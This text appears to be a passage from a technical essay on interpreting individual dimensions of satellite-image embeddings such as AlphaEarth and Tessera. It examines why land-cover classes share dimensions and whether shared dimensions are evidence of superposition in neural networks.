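where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 64 if it is spread equally over 64. For AlphaEarth it was 13.3. This does not mean that 13 of the original dimensions would be enough, because each principal component mixes all 64. Near copies were also uncommon, since only 47 of the 2,016 pairs of dimensions had a correlation above 0.5 in size.

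The researchers then used linear regression on all 64 dimensions to find the direction that best predicts each of several properties. They fitted one regression to the whole country and others to groups of 100 neighbouring locations. If a property had the same direction everywhere, the cosine of the angle between its local and national directions would be close to 1, compared with about 0.10 for random directions.

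| Property | Cosine between local and national directions | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.14 | 82° |
| Temperature | 0.21 | 78° |
| Vegetation greenness | 0.28 | 74° |
| Elevation | 0.36 | 69° |

The national regressions still predicted these properties well, so the embedding contains the information. But the weight to give a single dimension seems to vary from place to place. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe the national dictionary as useful but only locally approximate. They also caution that calling A59 a temperature dimension does not mean that A59 alone encodes temperature, because groups of dimensions encode it together.

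Part of the change in direction may be noise, since each local regression fitted 64 weights to only 100 locations. Fitting two regressions to separate samples from the same neighbourhood would show how much the direction varies by chance.

A direction can also turn without any change in what the dimensions mean. In a town with only bicycles and lorries, the direction from the average bicycle to the average lorry in the toy embedding is (0, 0, 1, 1). In a town with only horses and lorries, the direction from horse to lorry is (−1, −0.8, 0, 1). The angle between them is 64 degrees, although a lorry has the same embedding in both towns. Rahman and colleagues suggest a similar alternative explanation, that directions turn because natural processes vary across the country and local regressions capture local relationships.

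Either explanation is a problem for someone who gives d3 a fixed label. It identifies lorries perfectly in the first town but is useless for this in the second. An analyst who averaged over many towns might still rank d3 highly for lorries.

### Cropland within one state

Mughees and colleagues compared cultivated and uncultivated land in Maine, dimension by dimension. Studying a single state removes much of the continental geography that could inflate the count of 12 groups. In 31 of the 64 dimensions, the averages for the two kinds of land differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations, a common threshold for a large effect. The difference was medium in another 10 dimensions, small in 13 and almost zero in 10.

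If the values were normally distributed with equal spread, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71. All 31 dimensions would then pass the 0.65 cut-off for cropland, but the land-cover study has only eight dimensions in its cropland set and labels two of them exclusive. Even the strongest dimension in Maine, with a difference of about 2 standard deviations, could be used to classify only about 84% of a balanced sample correctly. The signal is therefore spread across many dimensions, and no single dimension separates the classes completely.

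Mughees and colleagues conclude that no dimension can be dropped without losing accuracy. When they removed the three dimensions that had failed at least one of their statistical tests, accuracy fell from 92.96% to 92.89% for a random forest and from 92.28% to 92.13% for logistic regression. These drops equal about 21 and 45 pixels in a test sample of 30,000, too few to show that the three dimensions matter.

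Their explanation of the disagreement with the land-cover study is more convincing. That study accepted a set of dimensions if it kept 98% of the full performance, while they asked whether accuracy fell at all. In Maine, logistic regression was 90.2% accurate with the first two principal components and 92.3% with all 64. Those two components kept 97.7% of the full accuracy, almost enough to pass the 98% test, even though the cropland signal appeared in most of the original dimensions. Finding a small sufficient set is therefore weak evidence of how widely the embedding spreads a category's signal.

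### An experiment that would separate the readings

The exclusive labels and the broad correlations can both be correct, because a label depends on how highly classifiers rank a dimension, while the correlations and AUROC scores describe the information it contains. A dimension that tracks tree cover can be informative about a dozen kinds of land and still appear only in the mangrove set.

The available results are consistent with two readings of a dimension such as A63. It may respond specifically to water, and its links to other categories may be due to geography. Or it may respond to something broader, such as how dark a surface is in infrared light, and water may be the category for which that is most useful.

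Comparing categories within small areas would help to decide between these explanations. An analyst could choose many areas that each contain water and several other land-cover classes, then calculate A63's AUROC for every pair of classes in each area. If A63 is specific to water, it should separate water from each of the other classes but not those classes from one another. If it tracks something broader, it should also separate some of the other pairs, such as forest and bare ground. Because every comparison would be between nearby pixels, differences between continents could not affect the result.

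The analyst should then delete A63 and retrain the classifiers for all the classes in the same areas. If A63 is specific to water but accuracy for water does not fall, other dimensions carry the same information. If accuracy falls for several classes, it is wrong to call A63 exclusive, even if the word only describes what the classifiers need. Repeating both steps with randomly rotated embeddings would show whether the original dimensions are more specific than arbitrary directions.

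Benson and colleagues have released code for scoring single dimensions against map classes, so the main new work would be restricting the comparisons to nearby pixels and to pairs of classes.

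## What do shared dimensions reveal about categories that overlap?

If a dimension tracks something broader than one category, the categories that share it may show what that is. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues read AlphaEarth's 23 shared dimensions in this way and gave each a "common trait". For example, they describe A40, which grassland and shrubland share, as tracking open vegetation of low to medium height. (Dimension numbers below are theirs, which appear to run one higher than Google's.)

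### Which categories share dimensions?

The researchers list the classes linked to each dimension but do not count how many dimensions each pair of classes shares. A count from their tables shows that grassland and shrubland share the most, with six (A03, A13, A40, A45, A60 and A62). Bare ground shares four with the moss and lichen class. The eleven classes form 55 pairs, and the total number of shared dimensions across them is 56, counting a dimension once for each pair that shares it.

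Some overlap would occur by chance. If two classes picked k and m of the 64 dimensions at random, they would share km/64 on average. Grassland has ten dimensions and shrubland has twelve, so they would share about 1.9. The bare ground class and the moss and lichen class would also share about 1.9. All pairs together would share about 46, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the observed total of 56 is only slightly higher than expected by chance.

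The probability that grassland and shrubland would share exactly j dimensions is

C(12, j) × C(52, 10 − j) / C(64, 10),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Adding this up for six or more gives about 0.002. But with 55 pairs to look through, the chance that at least one would have such an unlikely overlap is about 0.1. An analyst who had picked out grassland and shrubland in advance, as two obviously similar classes, could rely on the smaller figure.

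The comparison also assumes that all 64 dimensions are equally likely to be in a class's set. If the 21 dimensions in no class's set are useless for land cover, the random sets should be drawn from the other 43. Random sets the size of grassland's and shrubland's would then share 2.8 dimensions on average, and six or more about 2% of the time, so the overlap between those two classes is suggestive. The overlap between bare ground and the moss and lichen class is not unusual, because random sets of those sizes would share four or more dimensions about 8% of the time.

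### A property that both categories have

Two categories may share a dimension because it measures a property they have in common, as d1 does for cats and horses. To test this, an analyst needs a measurement of that property. The dimension should vary with the property within each category and have similar values for other categories that have it. For example, if A40 tracks low, open vegetation, its value should change as shrubland becomes taller and denser.

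Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, found good evidence of a common property in Tessera, using sparse autoencoder features instead of the original dimensions. They selected one group of features that responded to wind and bark-beetle damage in European forests and another that responded to logging. Most features were in both groups, and even those in only one group could not distinguish the two kinds of event in 309 matched pairs. This is probably because wind, beetles and logging all remove the tree canopy abruptly. Fire leaves a different surface. Features selected for fires in the western United States responded to European fires but not to European logging or wind damage, so the features do not simply respond to any disturbance.

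*Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* reports correlations that offer a rough check on single AlphaEarth dimensions. If the two numbering systems differ by one, five of the shared dimensions are among the 20 with the strongest correlations in the United States.

| Dimension | Classes that share it | Suggested common trait | Strongest correlation in the United States |
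|---|---|---|---|
| A15 | moss and lichen, snow and ice | high latitude, bright surface | night-time surface temperature, 0.64 |
| A34 | shrubland, tree cover | woody perennial plants | organic carbon in soil, 0.59 |
| A43 | grassland, moss and lichen | low vegetation | average air temperature, 0.68 |
| A51 | cropland, shrubland, tree cover | mixtures of crops and trees | average air temperature, −0.70 |
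| A59 | bare ground, moss and lichen | bright surface with little vegetation | average dew point of the air, 0.66 |

The result for A15 fits the suggested trait, since both classes occur in cold places. But a temperature variable was the strongest match for 26 of the 64 dimensions, so this agreement could easily be a coincidence. For A43, A51 and A59, the correlations suggest that climate may matter more than vegetation height, the mix of crops and trees or surface brightness. It is also doubtful that A34 tracks woody plants, because tree cover was one of the variables tested, and a dimension for woody plants would probably follow it more closely than soil carbon. These are only hints, since the classes may relate to a dimension differently outside the United States.

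### A boundary between the categories

A dimension can also help identify two categories because it tells them apart. In the toy embedding, d3 is in the smallest sets for both cats and horses because it is low for one and high for the other. The MDI ranking behind the AlphaEarth labels is unsigned, so it cannot show whether a shared dimension separates two categories or reflects a property they have in common.

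On one tile of Iowa farmland, Young and Keshav found that corn and developed land were concentrated at opposite ends of Tessera's dimension 47. Among the 2% of pixels with the lowest values, 93% were corn. Among the 2% with the highest values, 68% were developed land, such as roads and buildings. Soy tended to lie in between. A ranking that ignores sign could give this dimension a high score for both corn and developed land, and an analyst might then look for something cornfields and roads have in common.

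Across a larger set of farmland tiles, 99% of Tessera's dimensions had different classes dominating their two ends, so a dimension's label is incomplete unless it specifies whether the class is found at high or low values. The result does not mean that 99% of shared dimensions mark boundaries, because almost any dimension that varies with land cover will have different classes at its extremes.

Several of the "common traits" suggested for AlphaEarth are contrasts between classes. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues describe A36, shared by bare ground and wetland, as a soil moisture gradient. If they are right, dry ground and wetland are at opposite ends. They describe A62, shared by grassland, shrubland and water, as tracking riverside landscapes, but a dimension that is high for dry vegetation and low for water would be just as useful to all three classifiers.

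One can test a shared dimension by comparing the two categories on that dimension alone. If their values are similar, the dimension may track a common property, but if it separates them well, it marks a boundary between them.

### The same surroundings

Categories that occur in the same places can share dimensions even if they have little else in common. Benson and colleagues found that only 9% of the variance of a typical AlphaEarth dimension lies within patches of land 640 metres across. In a worldwide sample, two categories from the same climate could therefore have similar values in many dimensions.

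The land-cover experiments avoided the simplest form of this problem because each classifier used data from only one rectangle of land. But the surroundings can still cause categories to share dimensions. If a rectangle contains only grassland and shrubland, separating grassland from the rest is the same task as separating shrubland from the rest, with the labels swapped. Both classifiers will rank the same dimensions highly, the ones that distinguish the two classes.

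Two categories can share a dimension because it separates them, as the toy embedding shows. In a town with only cats and horses, d3 is the best dimension for both. Their common property, being animals, doesn't help either classifier, because every input has it. If grassland and shrubland often occur together with little else around them, their six shared dimensions could be the ones where they differ most.

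To check this, an analyst could look at areas that contain grassland or shrubland but not both. If the two classes still depend on the same dimensions, swapped labels cannot be the reason. The researchers recorded the location of every experiment, so they could sort their existing results this way without running new experiments.

### Mixed pixels and wrong labels

The categories may also overlap in the data itself. WorldCover gives each ten-metre square one class, even if it is half grass and half shrubs, and some of its labels are wrong. AlphaEarth also uses the surrounding pixels when it calculates an embedding, so the embedding for a square of pure grass may partly reflect the shrubs next to it.

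Tsendbazar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *WorldCover Product Validation Report*, measured how often this happens in the map that the AlphaEarth study used. They compared the map with 1.9 million ten-metre squares that thirty regional experts had labelled by eye from detailed images. The map matched the experts' labels on 74.4% of the land, but agreement was much lower for some classes. The experts labelled only 38.6% of the map's shrubland as shrubland, and about a third of it as grassland.

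The table compares the shared dimensions with the land on which the map and the experts confused the two classes, in either direction.

| Pair | Shared dimensions | Expected from random sets | Land confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland and shrubland | 6 | 1.9 | 4.5% |
| Bare ground and moss and lichen | 4 | 1.9 | 0.7% |
| Shrubland and tree cover | 3 | 1.1 | 3.6% |
| Cropland and grassland | 3 | 1.3 | 2.5% |
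| Built-up and moss and lichen | 3 | 0.9 | none recorded |
| Bare ground and grassland | 2 | 1.6 | 2.9% |
| Grassland and tree cover | 1 | 0.9 | 4.0% |
| Grassland and moss and lichen | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6% |
| Mangroves and moss and lichen | 1 | 0.8 | none recorded |

The most confused pair of categories also shares the most dimensions, but among the other pairs, confusion corresponds poorly to the number of shared dimensions. Grassland and tree cover are almost as easily confused but share only A28. Disagreements between the map and the experts over moss and lichen involve grassland more often than bare ground, yet moss and lichen shares four dimensions with bare ground and one with grassland. Built-up land shares three dimensions with moss and lichen, although the validation recorded no confusion between them.

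A simple calculation also suggests that wrong labels are not enough to explain the overlap between grassland and shrubland. A dimension that was 1 on all true grassland and 0 everywhere else would be 1 on about 34% of the land mapped as shrubland and 25% of the remaining land, so its AUROC for shrubland would be only 0.5 + (0.34 − 0.25)/2, or about 0.54. A perfect detector of true shrubland would have an AUROC of about 0.50 for mapped grassland. These are worldwide averages, and label errors could matter more in particular regions.

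The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to what the land looks like, which is probably too generous to the map. WorldCover is based on images from the Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites, and AlphaEarth's embeddings come partly from the same satellites, so the same grassland may resemble shrubland in both. Young and Keshav warn more generally that errors in a reference map and an embedding may not be independent when both come from similar satellite data.

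Poor labels also affect exclusive dimensions. Wetland has four, more than any other class, but the experts agreed with the label on only 27.8% of the land mapped as wetland. They called slightly more of it grassland than wetland. The four dimensions may track whatever causes land to be mapped as wetland, even when it isn't wetland.

The true error rate is probably higher where classes meet. In the 2020 validation, the researchers left out about 10% of the squares because they differed from most of their neighbours, so a small error in image position could change their label. Tsendbazar, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in *WorldCover Product Validation Report* (2022) that this favoured uniform areas. For the 2021 map, they kept every square but also accepted the most common label around it. Agreement rose to 76.7% overall and 49.1% for shrubland. Part of the gain may come from the change in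 scoring, but the map also improved. In Andalusia, for example, the earlier version had labelled much of the dry shrubland as bare ground or grassland.

Repeating the AlphaEarth experiments with the 2021 map would therefore be a useful check. A stricter check would use only squares that have the same label as all their neighbours and on which several independent maps agree. If two classes no longer shared a dimension then, mixed pixels or wrong labels probably caused the original overlap. The experts' own labels would be better still, but the validation team keeps them private so that they remain independent of new maps.

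### Are shared dimensions transition zones?

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues interpret each shared dimension by first looking for a property that its classes have in common regardless of location, such as similar colours, structure or seasonal changes. If they don't find one, they use maps, satellite images and published research to look for places where the classes occur together.

An advantage of the procedure is that it tries the simpler kind of explanation first. However, it never compares the classes' values on the dimension, so it can mistake a boundary for a common property. It also has no step for concluding that the classes have nothing relevant in common. Researchers could probably find a connection between most pairs, because there are so many possible properties and places to choose from.

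They also suggest that many dimensions shared by two or three classes represent ecotones, the transition zones between kinds of landscape. Their interactive diagram places each dimension at the calculated centre of its classes, so a shared dimension's position between classes is not evidence for this idea.

A dimension could be related to a transition zone in two ways. It might be 0 in grassland, 1 in shrubland and about 0.5 where the two mix. Such a dimension marks the change from one to the other, but so would any dimension that separates them, including one labelled exclusive to shrubland. Alternatively, it might be low in both and high only where they mix. Only this second pattern would justify calling it a transition dimension, because it responds to the transition itself.

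An analyst could distinguish these patterns by following the dimension's value along lines that cross from one class into the other. Young and Keshav report such a result for a Tessera feature that responds to meadows. The feature was active on 2% of forest pixels more than 300 metres from a meadow and on 51% of pixels more than 100 metres inside one. A boundary feature would behave this way, and these two figures do not show a peak in between.

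Scale is another problem for AlphaEarth. If only 9% of a typical dimension's variance lies within 640 metres, most of its variation does not reflect the edges of individual woods or fields. It could still reflect a transition that spans hundreds of kilometres, such as the one from savanna to desert.

The proposal to use shared dimensions as early warnings of deforestation works only if those dimensions change before the land-cover class does. Young and Keshav searched Tessera for features that changed in the years before a mapped disturbance and found no clear effect. They studied events such as fires and clearings, so slow degradation might still give some warning.

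### A persuasive case and a doubtful one

Grassland and shrubland are the strongest case for interpreting shared dimensions. They share six, three times as many as random sets would, and they resemble each other in ways that satellites can detect. Both are open, low vegetation, and one often blends into the other. The shared dimensions are good evidence that the two classes are related in the embedding, but they don't show how, because every explanation above fits this pair. The two classes have a common property, a boundary that is hard to draw, many mixed or wrong labels, and often the same surroundings.

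The explanation for A53, which mangroves share with the moss and lichen category, is much less convincing. The researchers label it "extreme conditions" because mangroves tolerate salt and lichens tolerate cold or drought. But salt stress and cold stress need not look alike from space, and mangroves are dense evergreen trees on warm coasts, while moss and lichen form a thin layer on cold or rocky ground.

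Confused labels and shared surroundings probably don't explain why mangroves share A53 with moss and lichen, because the validation recorded no confusion between the two classes and they rarely occur together. But the overlap may be chance. Mangroves have four dimensions and moss and lichen has twelve, and random sets of those sizes would share at least one 57% of the time. Even if it isn't chance, A53 might track something like the density of vegetation, which would be higher for mangroves than for open water and lower for lichens than for grass.

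If the "extreme conditions" label is right, A53 should have similar values for mangroves, lichens, and plants under other kinds of stress, such as those in salt marshes and deserts. Healthy rainforest and well-watered grassland should have different values.

The method is most useful here because it narrows a very large number of possible relationships down to 23 dimensions, each with a specific suggested description that anyone can check, since the embeddings and the map are public. An analyst could test these descriptions by writing down what each one predicts about its dimension, then swapping the descriptions among the dimensions and making predictions again. If the original descriptions did no better than the swapped ones, they would have little value even as hypotheses.

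### Words with several senses

Ambiguous words are a second case of overlapping categories. Older language models gave each word a single embedding, regardless of its meaning in a particular sentence. "Lamb" can mean a living thing or food, so its embedding must represent both, much as one satellite pixel may represent both grass and shrubs.

In 2019, researchers tested how well such embeddings kept a word's different meanings. Microsoft Research's *Analyzing ambiguity and word embeddings by probing semantic classes* describes their dataset, WIKI-PSE, which contains about 80,000 words from Wikipedia and 34 broad classes of meaning, such as food, animals and organisations. Links in Wikipedia's text showed which meaning each use of a word had. For each class, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict from the embedding alone whether a word belonged to it.

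The networks could often recover several classes from one embedding, even when the word had more than six. They did much worse on meanings that made up less than 30% of a word's uses. Another network could tell with 81.2% accuracy whether a word had one class or several. A single embedding can therefore represent several categories, but the less common ones may be hard to detect. Shrubs may likewise be hard to detect from the embedding of a pixel that contains only a few, though the threshold could be quite different from 30%.

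These results do not show whether the categories share dimensions, because each network could use the whole embedding. But they point to a problem with scoring dimensions by category. If "lamb" belongs to both food and living things, a dimension that responds to "lamb" will tend to score well for both. Rescoring the dimensions without words that belong to both categories would show how much of the sharing comes from those words.

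Newer models produce different internal values for each use of a word, so a unit could in principle respond to only one of the word's meanings. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested whether units that respond to several meanings combine unrelated concepts or just respond to the word itself. They used 407 ambiguous words and nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The main experiment compared four kinds of sentence pair.

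| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender, then as a riverside |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, the same word used with different meanings produced more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare models and layers, the researchers divided this gap by the gap between the most similar pairs (the same word with the same meaning) and the least similar pairs (two unrelated words). In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so the word itself mattered less in later layers but still mattered more than its meaning.

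They then looked for units in GPT-2 that responded consistently to a particular word, without using any information about its meaning. Of these, 67.3% hardly distinguished between the word's two meanings, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly. For many units, then, a lender and a riverside overlap simply because both are called "bank". An analyst who considered only meanings would miss this shared property, just as one who ignored size would miss what horses and lorries have in common.

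The evidence that these units carry no information about meaning is weaker. In one test, units that hardly distinguished between meanings individually were together only 41.9% accurate at identifying the meaning. But in another, with 20 different words, such units were 83.6% accurate, compared with 88.3% for all units. Each unit may carry a little information about meaning that becomes useful when combined with the others.

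Even in sparse autoencoders, between 18% and 36% of the features that were active for ambiguous words responded similarly to both meanings. One of these features did so for 232 words, which the researchers take as evidence that it tracks word form. However, it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly identify any particular word. A unit that responds similarly to both meanings may be tracking something other than the word that both sentences have in common, such as their grammar.

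The researchers also applied a correction for word form to a standard measure of how many unrelated concepts a unit responds to. The correction removed 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 units that the measure had flagged. They consider this a low estimate because they corrected only for the 50 clearest detectors of each word. The correction still leaves most of the flagged units unexplained by word form.

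The same design could test whether AlphaEarth's shared dimensions track land cover or location. An analyst would compare pixels of different classes in the same small area with pixels of the same class in distant areas. If A40's values were closer for grassland and forest a kilometre apart than for grassland on two continents, A40 would depend more on location than on land cover.

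## Is a shared dimension evidence of superposition?

Researchers often use superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, to explain units that respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of their field. If superposition explained AlphaEarth's shared dimensions, the model would have stored unrelated features in the same dimensions because 64 were too few for everything it represents. But categories can share a dimension for other reasons, and a model can use superposition even when a test finds a dimension exclusive to one category.

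### How more features than dimensions can fit

A feature here is a property that a network represents by a direction, whether or not people have a category for it. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of another. This unwanted part is called interference.

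Elhage and colleagues studied interference in very small networks for which they had chosen the features themselves. Each input was a list x of feature values. A feature was usually 0 and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into fewer dimensions and then tried to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and h is the compressed input. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each feature's direction. The vector b contains learned constants, and the ReLU replaces negative results with 0.

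*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions are 120 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.5. The table shows what the network would read off if b were 0.

| Colours present | h | Red, green and blue before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
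|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| red, and green at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When red is present alone, it produces a reading of −0.5 for each of the other colours. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the result is exact. Two equally strong colours each come out at half strength, and a weak green reads as zero when a strong red is present. A more elaborate decoder could correct these errors when at most two colours are present, because the two numbers then determine the colours uniquely, but no decoder could distinguish all three colours at full strength from none.

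Packing therefore works best when few features are present at once. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the benefit for two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise. A ReLU decoder fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. Its expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that gives the whole dimension to one feature and treats the other as always absent. Packing has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 5% it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

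The small networks learned to make this trade-off. Elhage and colleagues trained some of them to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, because interference always raised the loss at least as much as storing the extra features lowered it.

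Those networks had no preferred axes. In another experiment, the researchers also applied a ReLU to the compressed dimensions, which made features more likely to align with individual dimensions. With ten features and five dimensions, every dimension held a single feature when the features were present at least half the time. When they were present 5% to 8% of the time, every dimension was shared. Some frequencies in between produced both kinds of dimension in one network. Superposition can therefore cause shared dimensions, but finding a shared dimension does not show that superposition caused it.

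### Shared dimensions with room to spare

Rotation is the simplest alternative to superposition as an explanation for shared dimensions. It can make every dimension respond to several features while the feature directions stay perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between feature directions rather than by what single dimensions respond to.

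This matters for AlphaEarth, whose design does little to align features with its dimensions. Suppose its 64-dimensional embedding held only ten features, along perpendicular but otherwise arbitrary directions. Each feature would typically contribute 1/√64, or 12.5%, of its size to each dimension. Every dimension would then mix all ten features, even though the embedding had room for 54 more perpendicular features.

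Random starting values can also make features share a unit. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and use theory and experiments to show that it can occur even when a network has more than enough units. Before training, two features may by chance both connect strongly to the same unit. Regularisation (a penalty that discourages large values) or noise in the units can then strengthen the overlap during training. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the work, presents this as a second explanation that can apply alongside the usual one.

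Features can share a unit by chance even when many units are free. If eleven features each settled on one of 64 units at random, the probability that at least two would share a unit is about 60%, even though at least 53 units would be unused. With 640 units, it would still be about 8%. If two features that share a unit never occur together, the overlap may increase the loss very little, so training would do little to separate them.

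A calculation may also require a mixture. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. It can do this by combining squares:

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

A unit can respond to more than one feature without superposition. For example, a unit that calculates x + y responds to both inputs, so an analyst who varies one at a time may call it polysemantic, even though the problem has only two quantities and needs only two dimensions. A network may also use one unit for two features that are strongly correlated in its training data. The essay still describes superposition as a likely cause of much of the polysemanticity in real networks, and it gives no confirmed example of another cause in a real model.

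### One feature that serves several categories

Categories may also share a dimension because the same feature helps to recognise all of them. Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2004, 2007) deliberately used shared features when they trained detectors for many kinds of object, each of which combined simple image features. When they trained the detectors separately, the total number of features grew in proportion to the number of classes. When they trained them together, each new feature could serve whichever group of classes benefited most, and the total needed for a given accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes. Going from 20 classes to 40 then takes about as many extra features as going from 10 to 20.

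The separately trained detectors tended to use features specific to one kind of object, while the jointly trained ones used generic features that resembled edges. An edge can help detect several kinds of object because they all have edges. A lack of room does not explain the use of generic features, because the training procedure could keep adding features.

If a dimension combines two unrelated features, separating them makes the embedding easier to understand. But if it holds one feature that several categories share, splitting it by category hides what they have in common. In the toy embedding, replacing "large" with one feature for horses and another for lorries would hide that both are large.

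The same numbers can fit both descriptions. Using only d1 and d3, a cat is (1, 0), a horse (1, 1), a lorry (0, 1) and a bicycle (0, 0). If the features are "animal" and "large", there are two features in two perpendicular dimensions and no superposition. If they are "cat", "horse" and "lorry", there are three features in two dimensions, and the horse direction overlaps with the other two. A ReLU can still recover all three:

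- cat = ReLU(d1 − d3)
- horse = ReLU(d1 + d3 − 1)
- lorry = ReLU(d3 − d1)

The second description meets Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires overlapping directions and one decoder that recovers every feature accurately. Whether this embedding uses superposition therefore depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues suggest counting a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably devote a unit to it. That is hard to check, and accuracy on the four categories is not enough to determine whether the embedding uses superposition.

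If units in a language model respond to both meanings of "bank" because of crowding, a larger set of features should separate the meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa compared sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The share of active features that responded similarly to both meanings was almost the same in each. This result fits a single feature for the word better than two meanings sharing a feature for lack of room. About 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic had a word in common, though the share would probably be lower in ordinary text because their data consists of ambiguous words.

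Broad similarities between categories have a similar effect. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class. In GPT-2, the lists of most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews, the two classes in the IMDB dataset, had more than 60% of their neurons in common. Random lists would have 30% in common, so the overlap is not due to chance. But neurons that respond to film reviews in general, or just to English prose, would be on both lists without combining two concepts.

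Overlapping feature directions can reflect a real relationship between the features. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues distinguish two reasons for overlap in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). A model might reuse the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra because the two topics rarely appear together. It might also place the days of the week in a common set of dimensions to represent their repeating order. Both cases can involve more features than dimensions, but separating the days into unrelated features would lose information about how they are related.

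### Testing a claim about CLIP

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) inferred superposition from overlapping categories. They wanted to know why the image-and-text model CLIP has trouble linking objects with their properties. For example, when they gave CLIP the phrase "a green square" and a picture with a red square and a green circle, it responded to both shapes.

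In one experiment, researchers embedded photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and plotted the results with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that similar items stay close together. Most classes formed separate clusters, but dogs, cats, horses and deer overlapped somewhat. They described this overlap as a hint of superposition.

The plot is very weak evidence for superposition. All four classes are four-legged mammals, so CLIP may place them close together because they share many properties. Ten classes are also far too few to crowd a 768-number embedding. CLIP may well store more than 768 features, but we can't count them from the plot, which shows where images lie rather than the angles between feature directions. Reducing 768 dimensions to two can also create overlap that is absent from the full embedding.

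The small networks of Elhage and colleagues also give no reason to expect overlap between similar categories in particular. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Features that often occurred together were perpendicular if there was room and side by side if there was not. The closeness of dogs and cats could therefore be a sign of crowding if they often appeared together in CLIP's training images and CLIP lacked room to separate them, but the study tested neither condition.

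A second experiment looked for neurons that responded to several features. The researchers made 500 simple images, each with one to five objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. They found a neuron that responded to circles, squares, pink and red. The layer has 1,024 neurons, more than enough for each of the 16 features to have its own, so the finding does not show why this neuron is shared.

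They then tested whether superposition makes features harder to separate. For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most and calculated what share of the features in those images each feature made up. They call this share aᵢ(f) for feature f and neuron i. Their measure of superposition between two features added up the shares for 1,000 neurons:

S(f, g) = Σᵢ [aᵢ(f) + aᵢ(g)] / (sum of neuron i's shares for all 16 features).

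The shares for each neuron add up to 1, so S is the total for f plus the total for g. It does not depend on whether the same neurons respond to both f and g. S would be 1,000, its highest possible value, whether 500 neurons responded only to red and 500 only to squares, or all 1,000 responded equally to both.

Pairs with a higher S were closer together in CLIP's embedding and easier to confuse. The researchers call the correlation weak, but even a strong one would not show that shared neurons were responsible, because S does not measure sharing. Their examples of CLIP's mistakes are still useful evidence that it has trouble linking colours to shapes.

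### Superposition behind an exclusive dimension

A dimension can be exclusive to one category even when there is superposition. In the colour example, the first dimension is 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. On inputs with a single colour, it separates red perfectly but does not distinguish green from blue. Its folded AUROC is 1.0 for red and 0.75 for each of the others, whose scores fall to 0.5 once the analyst removes red. By the earlier tests, this dimension is exclusive to red, although the two dimensions hold three overlapping features. The second dimension is shared, with green at one end and blue at the other.

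Incomplete labels can also hide superposition. Suppose a dimension is high for water and for ten rare features that a land-cover map does not distinguish, such as solar farms and quarries. If each covers 0.1% of the remaining land, water has higher values than 99% of that land, so the AUROC for water is at least 0.99. An analyst using the map's eleven classes would call the dimension exclusive to water and miss the other ten features.

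Tests that use only a unit's strongest responses have a related weakness, because they can miss features that the unit represents more weakly. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to calculate the absolute values of many features at once. Many units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Their highest values came almost entirely from the main feature, and the others appeared only at lower values. The researchers note that this resembles reports about neurons in real language models.

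### What would count as evidence

Showing superposition in a trained model would require recovering more features than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues measure this by counting how many overlapping features per dimension a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy. The two opposite features in one dimension score 2 if they are rare enough, and the three colours score 1.5 if only one is present at a time. Perpendicular directions give at most one feature per dimension.

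For the two opposite features, linear regression can explain only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU explains about 95% when each feature is present 5% of the time. Poor results from linear regression therefore do not show that a feature is missing.

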